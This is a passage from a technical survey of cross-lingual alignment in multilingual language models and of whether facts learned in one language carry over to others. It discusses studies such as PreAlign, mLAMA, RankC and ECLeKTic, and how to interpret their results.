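Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Middle-Layer Representation Alignment for Cross-Lingual Transfer in Fine-Tuned LLMs*, tested newer models, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They alternated training steps on a task with steps that applied a contrastive loss to translated sentences at the middle layer. The main task was slot filling, in which the model labels parts of a command, such as the time in "wake me at nine". They trained the models on examples in five languages and tested them on 15 others. They aligned five of those 15, including Welsh, Javanese and Swahili, with English, using only a few hundred sentences for some.

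For Llama, the average F1 score in the 15 new languages rose from 60.2 to 61.7. The five aligned languages gained 3.8 points on average, while the other ten gained about 0.4. The five new languages with non-Latin scripts gained only 0.5. Aligning languages that already had plenty of text raised the average by just 0.2.

The choice of layer also mattered. Applying the loss at layer 8 of 32 lowered the score to 58.0, worse than no alignment. Applying it at the last layer gave 62.0, but the gains were less even across languages.

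The gains were smaller or mixed on other tasks. Llama's translations from English into three new languages improved by 1.5 BLEU, while translations into English improved by 0.5. For extracting names from longer texts, scores rose by 0.5 points in the new languages but fell by 1.0 in the training languages.

Transfer did not closely follow alignment in these experiments. In Llama, the share of sentences whose nearest neighbour was their translation rose from 39% to 73% for a gain of 1.5 points in slot filling. In Qwen, this share stayed at about 21%, yet slot filling improved by 1.8 points. After translation training, Qwen's share almost doubled, from 39% to 76%, with no improvement in COMET, a learned measure of translation quality. (The last two shares are probably too high, because some of the test sentences were in the translation training data.)

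Qwen's slot-filling gain may have come from seeing more text in the weak languages. Training on the same sentences without the alignment loss would test this.

*AlignX* (2025) presents a two-stage alignment method for language models and reports smaller gaps between languages on several benchmarks. It also reports gains in languages left out of the alignment training, and the pattern suggests that related languages benefit most.

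### Aligning before pretraining

In *PreAlign*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) aligned the languages before the model learned either one. They had GPT-4 translate every common English word in the training text, then used a contrastive loss to give each word and its translation similar vectors at every layer. This alignment training took about 500 steps, compared with 24,000 for pretraining. During pretraining, they replaced 5% of the input words with translations but never trained the model to produce the inserted words, so that it would not mix languages in its output.

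The first test used English and a copy of English with different tokens, like Fake-English in the previous section. The copy had 100 million tokens of training text, compared with 10 billion for English. The table shows results in the copied language.

| Alignment | Perplexity (lower is better) | XNLI | Using facts learned in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6 | 74.9% | 26.5% |
| During pretraining | 22.1 | 74.3% | 26.5% |
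| After pretraining | 19.7 | 75.5% | 28.4% |
| Before pretraining, with word replacement | 16.5 | 79.3% | 90.3% |

The last column shows accuracy on four-way multiple-choice questions about invented facts, where guessing gives 25%. Word replacement without early alignment reached only 30.2%, while early alignment without word replacement reached 85.7%. Timing therefore made a large difference, presumably because the model could use what it learned from English text for both languages from the start.

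The gains were smaller in real languages, where words don't match one-to-one. In a 1.3-billion-parameter model, XNLI accuracy rose by 4.5 points in Arabic, 3.2 in Chinese, 2.8 in Russian and 2.3 in German, while English fell by 0.4. Accuracy on the invented facts rose from 44–50% to 71–74%. These languages also had only 100 million tokens each, and the experiments with mixed-language text suggest that such help matters less when a language has far more text.

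### What alignment scores predict

If alignment scores predict performance, developers could estimate how well a model handles a language without testing it on a task. In *Predicting Multilingual Classification and Translation Performance of LLMs with Cross-Lingual Alignment*, Al Ali, Hämmerl and colleagues (2026) compared 27 ways of scoring alignment in Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3 across 44 languages. With the best scoring method for each model, alignment correlated with accuracy at 0.68 to 0.97 for topic classification and 0.70 to 0.97 for reading comprehension. These correlations are somewhat inflated, because each is the highest from up to 27 methods and because the alignment scores and tasks used texts from the same domain.

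For translation between two languages, the source language's alignment with English usually predicted quality better than its alignment with the target language. In the base version of Qwen3, the correlations were 0.82 for alignment with English and 0.59 for alignment with the target language. Al Ali and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the models use English as a pivot. But languages that align well with English also tend to align well with other languages, so the English score may measure the model's general ability in a language. That would also fit Brinton and colleagues' finding that one number per language explains most of the variation in translation quality.

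The pattern reversed for seven pairs of closely related languages, where direct alignment was the better predictor. This result is tentative because it rests on only 14 translation directions, and Al Ali and colleagues note that shared tokens may distort it.

*When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (2026) studied models that learn a task from examples in the prompt. Transfer between two languages correlated more strongly with their alignment in the model's last layer than with their linguistic similarity.

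### Why better alignment can fail to help

Some tasks depend on differences between languages. The right answer to "What number do I call in an emergency?" may depend on where the speaker lives, and the language of the question is a clue. *Rethinking Cross-lingual Alignment* (2025) found that existing alignment methods consistently improved the transfer of general knowledge but made answers less appropriate to the local culture. Steering the activations recovered some of the cultural knowledge, so alignment had suppressed that part rather than erased it.

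In other cases, the alignment training changes something that the task doesn't use. Veitsman, Liu and Schütze (2026), in *Why Better Cross-Lingual Alignment Fails for Better Cross-Lingual Transfer*, aligned XLM-R on one of four language pairs, such as German–English or Japanese–Kazakh. They tried every combination of a sentence loss, a token loss and ordinary masked-word prediction. They then trained on English examples and tested on nine other languages, either fine-tuning the whole model or training only a linear layer on the frozen model, as in probing.

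With full fine-tuning, alignment hardly mattered. Accuracy changed by −3 to +4 percentage points in tagging and by −4 to +1 in classifying topics. Fine-tuning can presumably learn most of what the alignment would have added, or undo it. The probes on the frozen model changed much more:

| Training before the probe | Tagging (63% without it) | Topics (72% without it) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden words only | +6 to +10 | −4 to +2 |
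| Sentence alignment only | +1 to +4 | +10 to +15 |
| Token alignment only | −9 to +1 | −20 to −6 |

For tagging, training the model to predict hidden words in the same text helped more than any alignment loss, and adding sentence alignment reduced the gain. Part of the apparent benefit of alignment in other studies could therefore come from the extra text. The token loss may do harm because it treats all the words in both sentences as matches, which could blur the differences between a sentence's nouns and verbs.

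Veitsman and colleagues attribute the failures to conflict between alignment training and task training. They compared the gradients, the directions in which each loss would change the model's weights. For topics, the gradients tended to point in slightly similar directions, while for tagging they were often close to perpendicular or slightly opposed. But gradients can be nearly perpendicular by chance, as can the language directions that Marinov and colleagues compared. A value near zero therefore suggests that alignment is irrelevant to the task rather than in conflict with it.

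The largest gain in the study, 10 to 15 points for topic probes, may not come from alignment between languages. Aligning Japanese with Kazakh helped about as much as aligning English with Kazakh, even though the probe was trained on English. The contrastive loss may instead produce better summaries of sentences in every language. Testing the same probes on English would help settle this. If they improved as much there, the loss would have made topics easier to detect in general, without making the English probe better suited to other languages.

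## Is a fact learned in one language available in the others?

The PreAlign models could answer questions in one language about invented facts that appeared in their training text only in another. Researchers can control which language an invented fact appears in, but when a model names the capital of France in Greek, it may have learned that fact from English or Greek text.

### Filling in the blank

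Researchers usually write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital, Paris). They turn it into a sentence with a gap, "The capital of France is ___", and check whether the model fills the gap with the object. This test is called a cloze probe and, unlike the probes in earlier sections, has no weights to train. In 2019, Petroni and colleagues built LAMA, an English collection of such sentences in which every answer is a single token.

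That requirement is hard to meet in other languages. *Hamburg* is one token for mBERT, but French *Hambourg* is two. mBERT fills a fixed number of gaps, so the researcher has to decide how many to leave. *X-FACTR* (Jiang, Anastasopoulos and colleagues, 2020) used handwritten prompts in 23 languages, tried every number of gaps up to five or ten, and kept the answer with the highest model confidence. Accuracy was below 15% even in languages with plenty of text, and below 5% in some with little. Giving mBERT the right number of gaps raised accuracy by 75% on average, so choosing the length was a large part of the problem. For "Enrique Iglesias used to communicate in ___", one decoding method replaced the correct answer, "Spanish", with "his own words".

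Kassner, Dufter and Schütze (2021), in *Multilingual LAMA*, avoided such answers by giving the model a list of candidates for each relation, for example only cities. Their dataset, mLAMA, covers 53 languages. A candidate e with l tokens gets the score

$$\text{score}(e)=\frac{1}{l}\sum_{i=1}^{l}\log p(e_i\mid t_l)$$

where t_l is the sentence with l gaps and e_i is the candidate's i-th token. Averaging prevents a name from losing just because it is long. Two tokens with a probability of 0.3 each tie with a single token at 0.3, whereas multiplying their probabilities would give 0.09. For answers of several tokens, restricting the model to the candidates raised average accuracy from 3% to 17%.

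Both studies found little overlap between languages in mBERT. Of the facts mBERT got right in X-FACTR, half were right in only one language and just 3% in more than five. These 3% were mostly facts whose answer is part of the subject's name, so mBERT could copy it. The language of the question also biased the answers. When Kassner and colleagues asked where the same things were created, mBERT's most frequent answer was Japan in English, Germany in German and Italy in Italian. Taking the most common answer across languages raised accuracy to 41.1%, from 35.0% for English alone. Some of that gain probably comes from cancelling out these national biases.

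### Agreement without accuracy

Two languages can agree on a wrong answer, which accuracy doesn't show. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza (2023), in *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models*, therefore proposed a separate score, RankC, which compares how the model ranks the same N candidates in two languages:

$$\mathrm{RankC}=\sum_{j=1}^{N}w_j\,P@j,\qquad w_j=\frac{e^{N-j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N}e^{N-k}}$$

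P@j is the share of the top j candidates that the two languages have in common, and the final score is the average over all questions. The weights fall quickly (0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 with three candidates), so the top of the ranking matters most.

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of China and ranks the candidates Beijing, Shanghai, Tokyo in English and Shanghai, Beijing, Tokyo in Hungarian. The first candidates differ, but the top two candidates are the same in both languages, as are the top three, so RankC is 0.335. If the Hungarian ranking were Beijing, Tokyo, Shanghai, RankC would be 0.878. If both rankings were Shanghai, Beijing, Tokyo, it would be 1, even though both answers would be wrong.

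Qi and colleagues selected 6,792 questions available in all 17 of their languages. RankC averaged only 25% across language pairs in BLOOM-3B, and two random rankings of ten candidates would already score about 16%. Accuracy rose from 21.1% to 26.0% between the smallest and largest of four BLOOM models, but RankC rose by only two points.

Consistency was highest among languages written in Latin letters, including Vietnamese and Turkish. This may reflect shared knowledge, but many names are spelled the same in these languages, so a model that simply favours frequent names would also rank the candidates similarly in all of them. A small editing experiment provides more direct evidence. When Qi and colleagues changed the model's weights to insert new facts in English, the facts carried over only to languages with a high RankC with English.

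### A woman with a masculine verb

To cover 53 languages, Kassner and colleagues machine-translated each template once and inserted the names. The resulting sentences are often ungrammatical. In Russian, the past tense agrees with the subject's gender, so "was born" is *rodilsya* for a man and *rodilas'* for a woman. The mLAMA template has only the masculine form, so even the sentence about the mathematician Sofya Kovalevskaya uses *rodilsya*. The place name also needs a case ending, which the template doesn't supply. X-FACTR's handmade prompts include options for gender and case.

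Kassner and colleagues checked whether bad templates mattered. Templates corrected by native speakers made little difference in German, Hindi and Japanese, but a corrected template still has the same form for every subject. A better test compared mLAMA's templates with X-FACTR's more careful ones in 14 languages, and mLAMA's did slightly better (24% against 23%). So grammar seemed not to matter much when mBERT chose from a list of candidates.

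In *Measuring the Effect of Disfluency in Multilingual Knowledge Probing Benchmarks*, Semenov and Sennrich (2025) reached a different conclusion for a newer model, Llama-2-7B. They inserted the names into the English templates before translating the whole sentence. The table shows how often the model ranked the right answer above up to 50 alternatives.

| Prompt | Russian | Czech | Ukrainian | Croatian |
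|---|---|---|---|---|
| mLAMA template | 51.2% | 57.9% | 48.8% | 70.7% |
| Whole sentence, Google Translate | 58.6% | 67.0% | 52.5% | 70.4% |
| Whole sentence, ChatGPT | 54.5% | 61.5% | 49.2% | 65.3% |

Bad prompts therefore account for some of what looked like missing knowledge in Russian and Czech. But grammar may not be the whole reason, since Vietnamese and Indonesian also gained a lot and their verbs don't agree with the subject. Google Translate could translate each name in its own way, whereas ChatGPT had to use the names in Wikidata, the database behind mLAMA. More familiar names could explain part of Google's advantage.

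The columns aren't comparable, because mLAMA includes a fact in a language only if both names have a translation in that language. On average, 43% of the facts qualify. Croatian's high score may reflect more famous subjects in the Croatian set, so it doesn't show that Llama-2 has learned more from Croatian than from Russian. Kassner and colleagues dealt with this by dividing each language's accuracy by English accuracy on the same facts. By this measure, mBERT's accuracy was less than 60% of its English accuracy in 32 of the 53 languages.

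### Facts from a single Wikipedia

Even with better prompts, we can't tell where an answer came from. In *ECLeKTic*, Goldman, Shaham and colleagues (2025) tried to select facts that a model had probably read in only one language. They looked for Wikipedia articles that existed in just one of 12 languages, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, who dubs Brad Pitt. They wrote 384 questions from these articles and translated each into the other 11 languages, with human checks.

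The ECLeKTic benchmark has two scores. Overall success is the share of cases in which a model answers correctly in both the article's language and the question's language. The transfer score is the same share, counting only questions the model got right in the article's language. Gemini 2.0 Pro had the highest overall success, at 41.6%, and a transfer score of 65.0%. (The scores appear to include each question in its original language, where transfer is 100% by definition. Without those cases, the transfer score would be about 62%.) Gemini 2.5 Pro later raised overall success to 52.6%, according to Google Research's blog post *ECLeKTic*.

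Retrieving the fact is harder than expressing it. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 34.5% without help, 41.4% when the prompt named the article's language, and 47.4% when the prompt also included the article's title. It scored 94.3% when given the article's text in the original language.

However, the transfer score also rises when a model gets better at the original questions. Suppose a model answers every question correctly half the time, at random, in every language. Its transfer score is only 50%, even though no language is at a disadvantage. Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, avoid this problem by asking each question ten times in each language. They plot the success rate in the new language against the rate in the original one and fit a line through the origin, whose slope is 1 if the languages do equally well. Between OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with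 20 and 120 billion parameters, the transfer score rose from 53.5% to 61%, but the slope stayed at about 0.82. Across 20 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7, they found clear progress over time but slower progress with size than accuracy suggests.

*Rethinking Cross-lingual Gaps from a Statistical Viewpoint* (2025) also uses repeated answers as evidence. It finds significant gaps on ECLeKTic for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5, and concludes that they arise mainly from answers varying more in the new language rather than being systematically wrong. If so, the fact is often available in the new language, but the model is less confident of it there.

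Script makes a large difference. Gemini 2.0 Pro's transfer score was 100% from German to Indonesian but 23.5% from Portuguese to Japanese. In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts*, Bandarkar, Ansell and Cohn (2026) analysed five models that reason before answering. A shared script raised the chance of a correct answer by about 12 percentage points on ECLeKTic and 13 on a second dataset, after accounting for how well each model reads each language. Neither a shared language family nor asking in the original language had a significant effect.

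In ECLeKTic, seven of the 12 languages use Latin letters and most of the others have a script to themselves, so language pairs that share a script are mostly pairs that use Latin letters. A question about Tobias Meister can contain the same spelling of his name in German and Indonesian. The model may then be retrieving a fact attached to familiar tokens, which requires less sharing between the languages than recognising the name in Japanese. Bandarkar and colleagues tested the role of names by starting the model's reasoning with the key name in its original language. For Qwen3-235B, this raised accuracy across scripts from 26.1% to 28.6%, while accuracy within a script stayed at 32.7%, so the gap shrank by more than a third.

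### Removing a fact from the training text

ECLeKTic assumes that a model has not read about a topic in Hindi if the topic has no Hindi article, but the topic can still appear in other Hindi text. To control what a model had read, Oji, Braun and colleagues further trained an English model with 572 million parameters on about 60 billion tokens of Persian in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026). In some versions, they first removed sentences about the 500 facts they would test. They mixed in some English text so that the model would not forget what it had learned.

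For each fact, the model chose among five answers. The four alternatives to the correct answer were either random or hard, and hard alternatives for a capital include the country's other large cities and neighbouring capitals. The transfer score is the model's Persian accuracy on facts it answered correctly in English, and the non-transfer score is its Persian accuracy on those it got wrong in English. All columns except the last use hard alternatives.

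| Persian training text | English accuracy | Persian accuracy | Transfer | Non-transfer | Persian, random alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 26.0% | 27.5% | 24.1% | 31.4% |
| Complete | 52.6% | 46.6% | 59.7% | 32.1% | 61.6% |
| Without sentences containing both subject and object | 52.8% | 40.0% | 48.9% | 30.1% | 54.2% |
| Without any sentence containing the subject | 51.6% | 32.4% | 39.9% | 24.4% | 42.4% |
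| Without random other sentences | 54.2% | 47.2% | 61.6% | 30.1% | 61.4% |

The model without Persian training scored 26.0%, slightly above the 20% expected from guessing. Training on the complete Persian text raised accuracy 20.6 points above this baseline, but training on the text without the subjects raised it by only 6.4 points. Removing a similar amount of unrelated text had no such effect, so losing the facts caused the drop. Removing only the sentences that contain both subject and object was not enough, because the model could still connect the two across neighbouring sentences. The non-transfer score of 30.1% fits this explanation, since those correct answers are unlikely to have come from English.

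The remaining 6.4 points are probably real but imprecise, because with 500 facts each accuracy has a standard error of about two points. The difference between transfer and non-transfer scores is better evidence that some facts transferred, at 15.5 points for the model trained without the subjects and 3.4 for the model without Persian. If the first model guessed correctly on 24.4% of the facts that didn't transfer, the same as its non-transfer score, then about a fifth of the facts it answered correctly in English were available in Persian. The share would be higher among facts it had learned in English, because some of its correct English answers were also lucky guesses.

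Randomly chosen alternative answers inflate the transfer score from 39.9% to 49.9%, because a model can use a Persian name alone to favour an Iranian city over three or four foreign ones. mLAMA's candidate lists contain every object for a relation, which gives models ample opportunity to use this shortcut.

Facts transferred better when their subjects were common in English text. Facts about subjects with fewer than 1,000 English mentions scored near the floor on transfer, while those about subjects with 100,000 to 10 million scored 46 to 51%. Oji and colleagues conclude that frequent exposure in English is necessary but not sufficient for transfer. The kind of fact probably matters as well. Countries are common subjects, and their capitals and continents were among the easiest facts, whereas places of death were near or below the floor. Comparing frequent and rare subjects within each relation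 would separate the effect of frequency from that of the kind of fact.

Subjects from the Persian-speaking world typically had about 280 English mentions, compared with 196,000 for the others. The transfer score was 25.0% for facts about these subjects and 41.5% for general facts. That comparison is weak because the model answered only 21.1% of the 114 Persian-related facts correctly in English, so the 25.0% is based on about 24 facts.

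Removing every mention of a subject also removes its Persian name, so to answer a question about Einstein, the model has to recognise a spelling it has never seen in Persian text. This is a stricter test than the usual case, in which a model has seen the name but not a particular fact about it. Oji and colleagues tried to restore the names by replacing the deleted sentences with neutral ones. Accuracy fell further, to 28.0%, but the neutral sentences helped slightly when the test was phrased as questions. These sentences were repetitive and may have harmed the model in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the failure comes from unfamiliar names.

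The study also covers only one very small model and one pair of languages, which have different scripts and almost no common vocabulary. Spanish might benefit much more from English. Larger models might also transfer more, although in Goldman and colleagues' tests of Qwen 2.5, increasing the size more than fivefold from 14 billion parameters added only about seven points to the transfer score.

### Where recall breaks down

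A model may fail to retrieve a fact, or retrieve it but fail to express it in the language of the question. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used the logit lens to distinguish these failures in Llama-3.2-3B, with questions in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, French and Spanish. When the model answered correctly, the English answer typically became the top-ranked prediction around layer 21, and the answer in the question's language replaced it in the last layers. The model was right only 21.3% of the time. In 21.7% of its errors, the correct English answer appeared in the middle layers but the final answer was wrong. In the other 78.3% of errors, the correct English answer never became the top-ranked prediction.

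As an earlier section explained, the lens can decode a language-neutral vector as English, so these results don't prove that retrieval happens in English. The model may also never have learned some of the missing facts in any language.

To correct the translation failures, Lu and colleagues subtracted the model's average activations on factual questions from its average activations on translation prompts and added the difference at layer 21. Among cases where the English answer was correct, the share of correct final answers rose from 39.6% to 67.7%. To improve retrieval, they averaged activations from prompts that contained five worked examples and added the result at layer 3. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy by 19 percentage points on average. Neither vector was specific to a language or relation, so they could not have supplied the facts themselves.

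But putting five examples in the prompt worked even better, so some of the original errors may have been failures to recognise what kind of answer the prompt required. The retrieval vector could have fixed those errors without making any fact more accessible across languages.

Names seem to be part of the problem in larger models too. In *On the Entity-Level Alignment in Crosslingual Consistency*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 12 models on 2,619 facts in 17 languages. They use "alignment" to mean whether a model can translate a fact's subject or object, not whether its vectors are close together. Models gave more consistent answers across language pairs when they translated the subjects better, with correlations above 0.7 in every model. When a model could not translate either name in either direction, it answered correctly in both languages less than 10% of the time.

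Translating names is not enough, however. Gemma 3 12B could translate at least one of the names in nearly every case, but it answered correctly in both languages only 64% of the time. Some of the correlation is unsurprising, because the model has to produce the object's name both to translate it and to answer the question. Liu and colleagues also count only correct answers as consistent, so a generally better model scores higher on both measures.

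Adding the English name in brackets after the subject gave stronger evidence that names matter. It raised recall from 71% to 76% in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 43% to 56% in OLMo 2 13B, which was trained mostly on English. The gains were largest for languages with non-Latin scripts, as they were when Bandarkar and colleagues supplied the original name.

Researchers could therefore extend the Persian experiment by again removing every sentence about the test subjects, but adding a list of their names in English and Persian to the training text. If accuracy rose well above 32.4%, the original model had the facts but could not connect them to the Persian names. If it stayed there, the problem would be retrieving the fact or expressing the answer.
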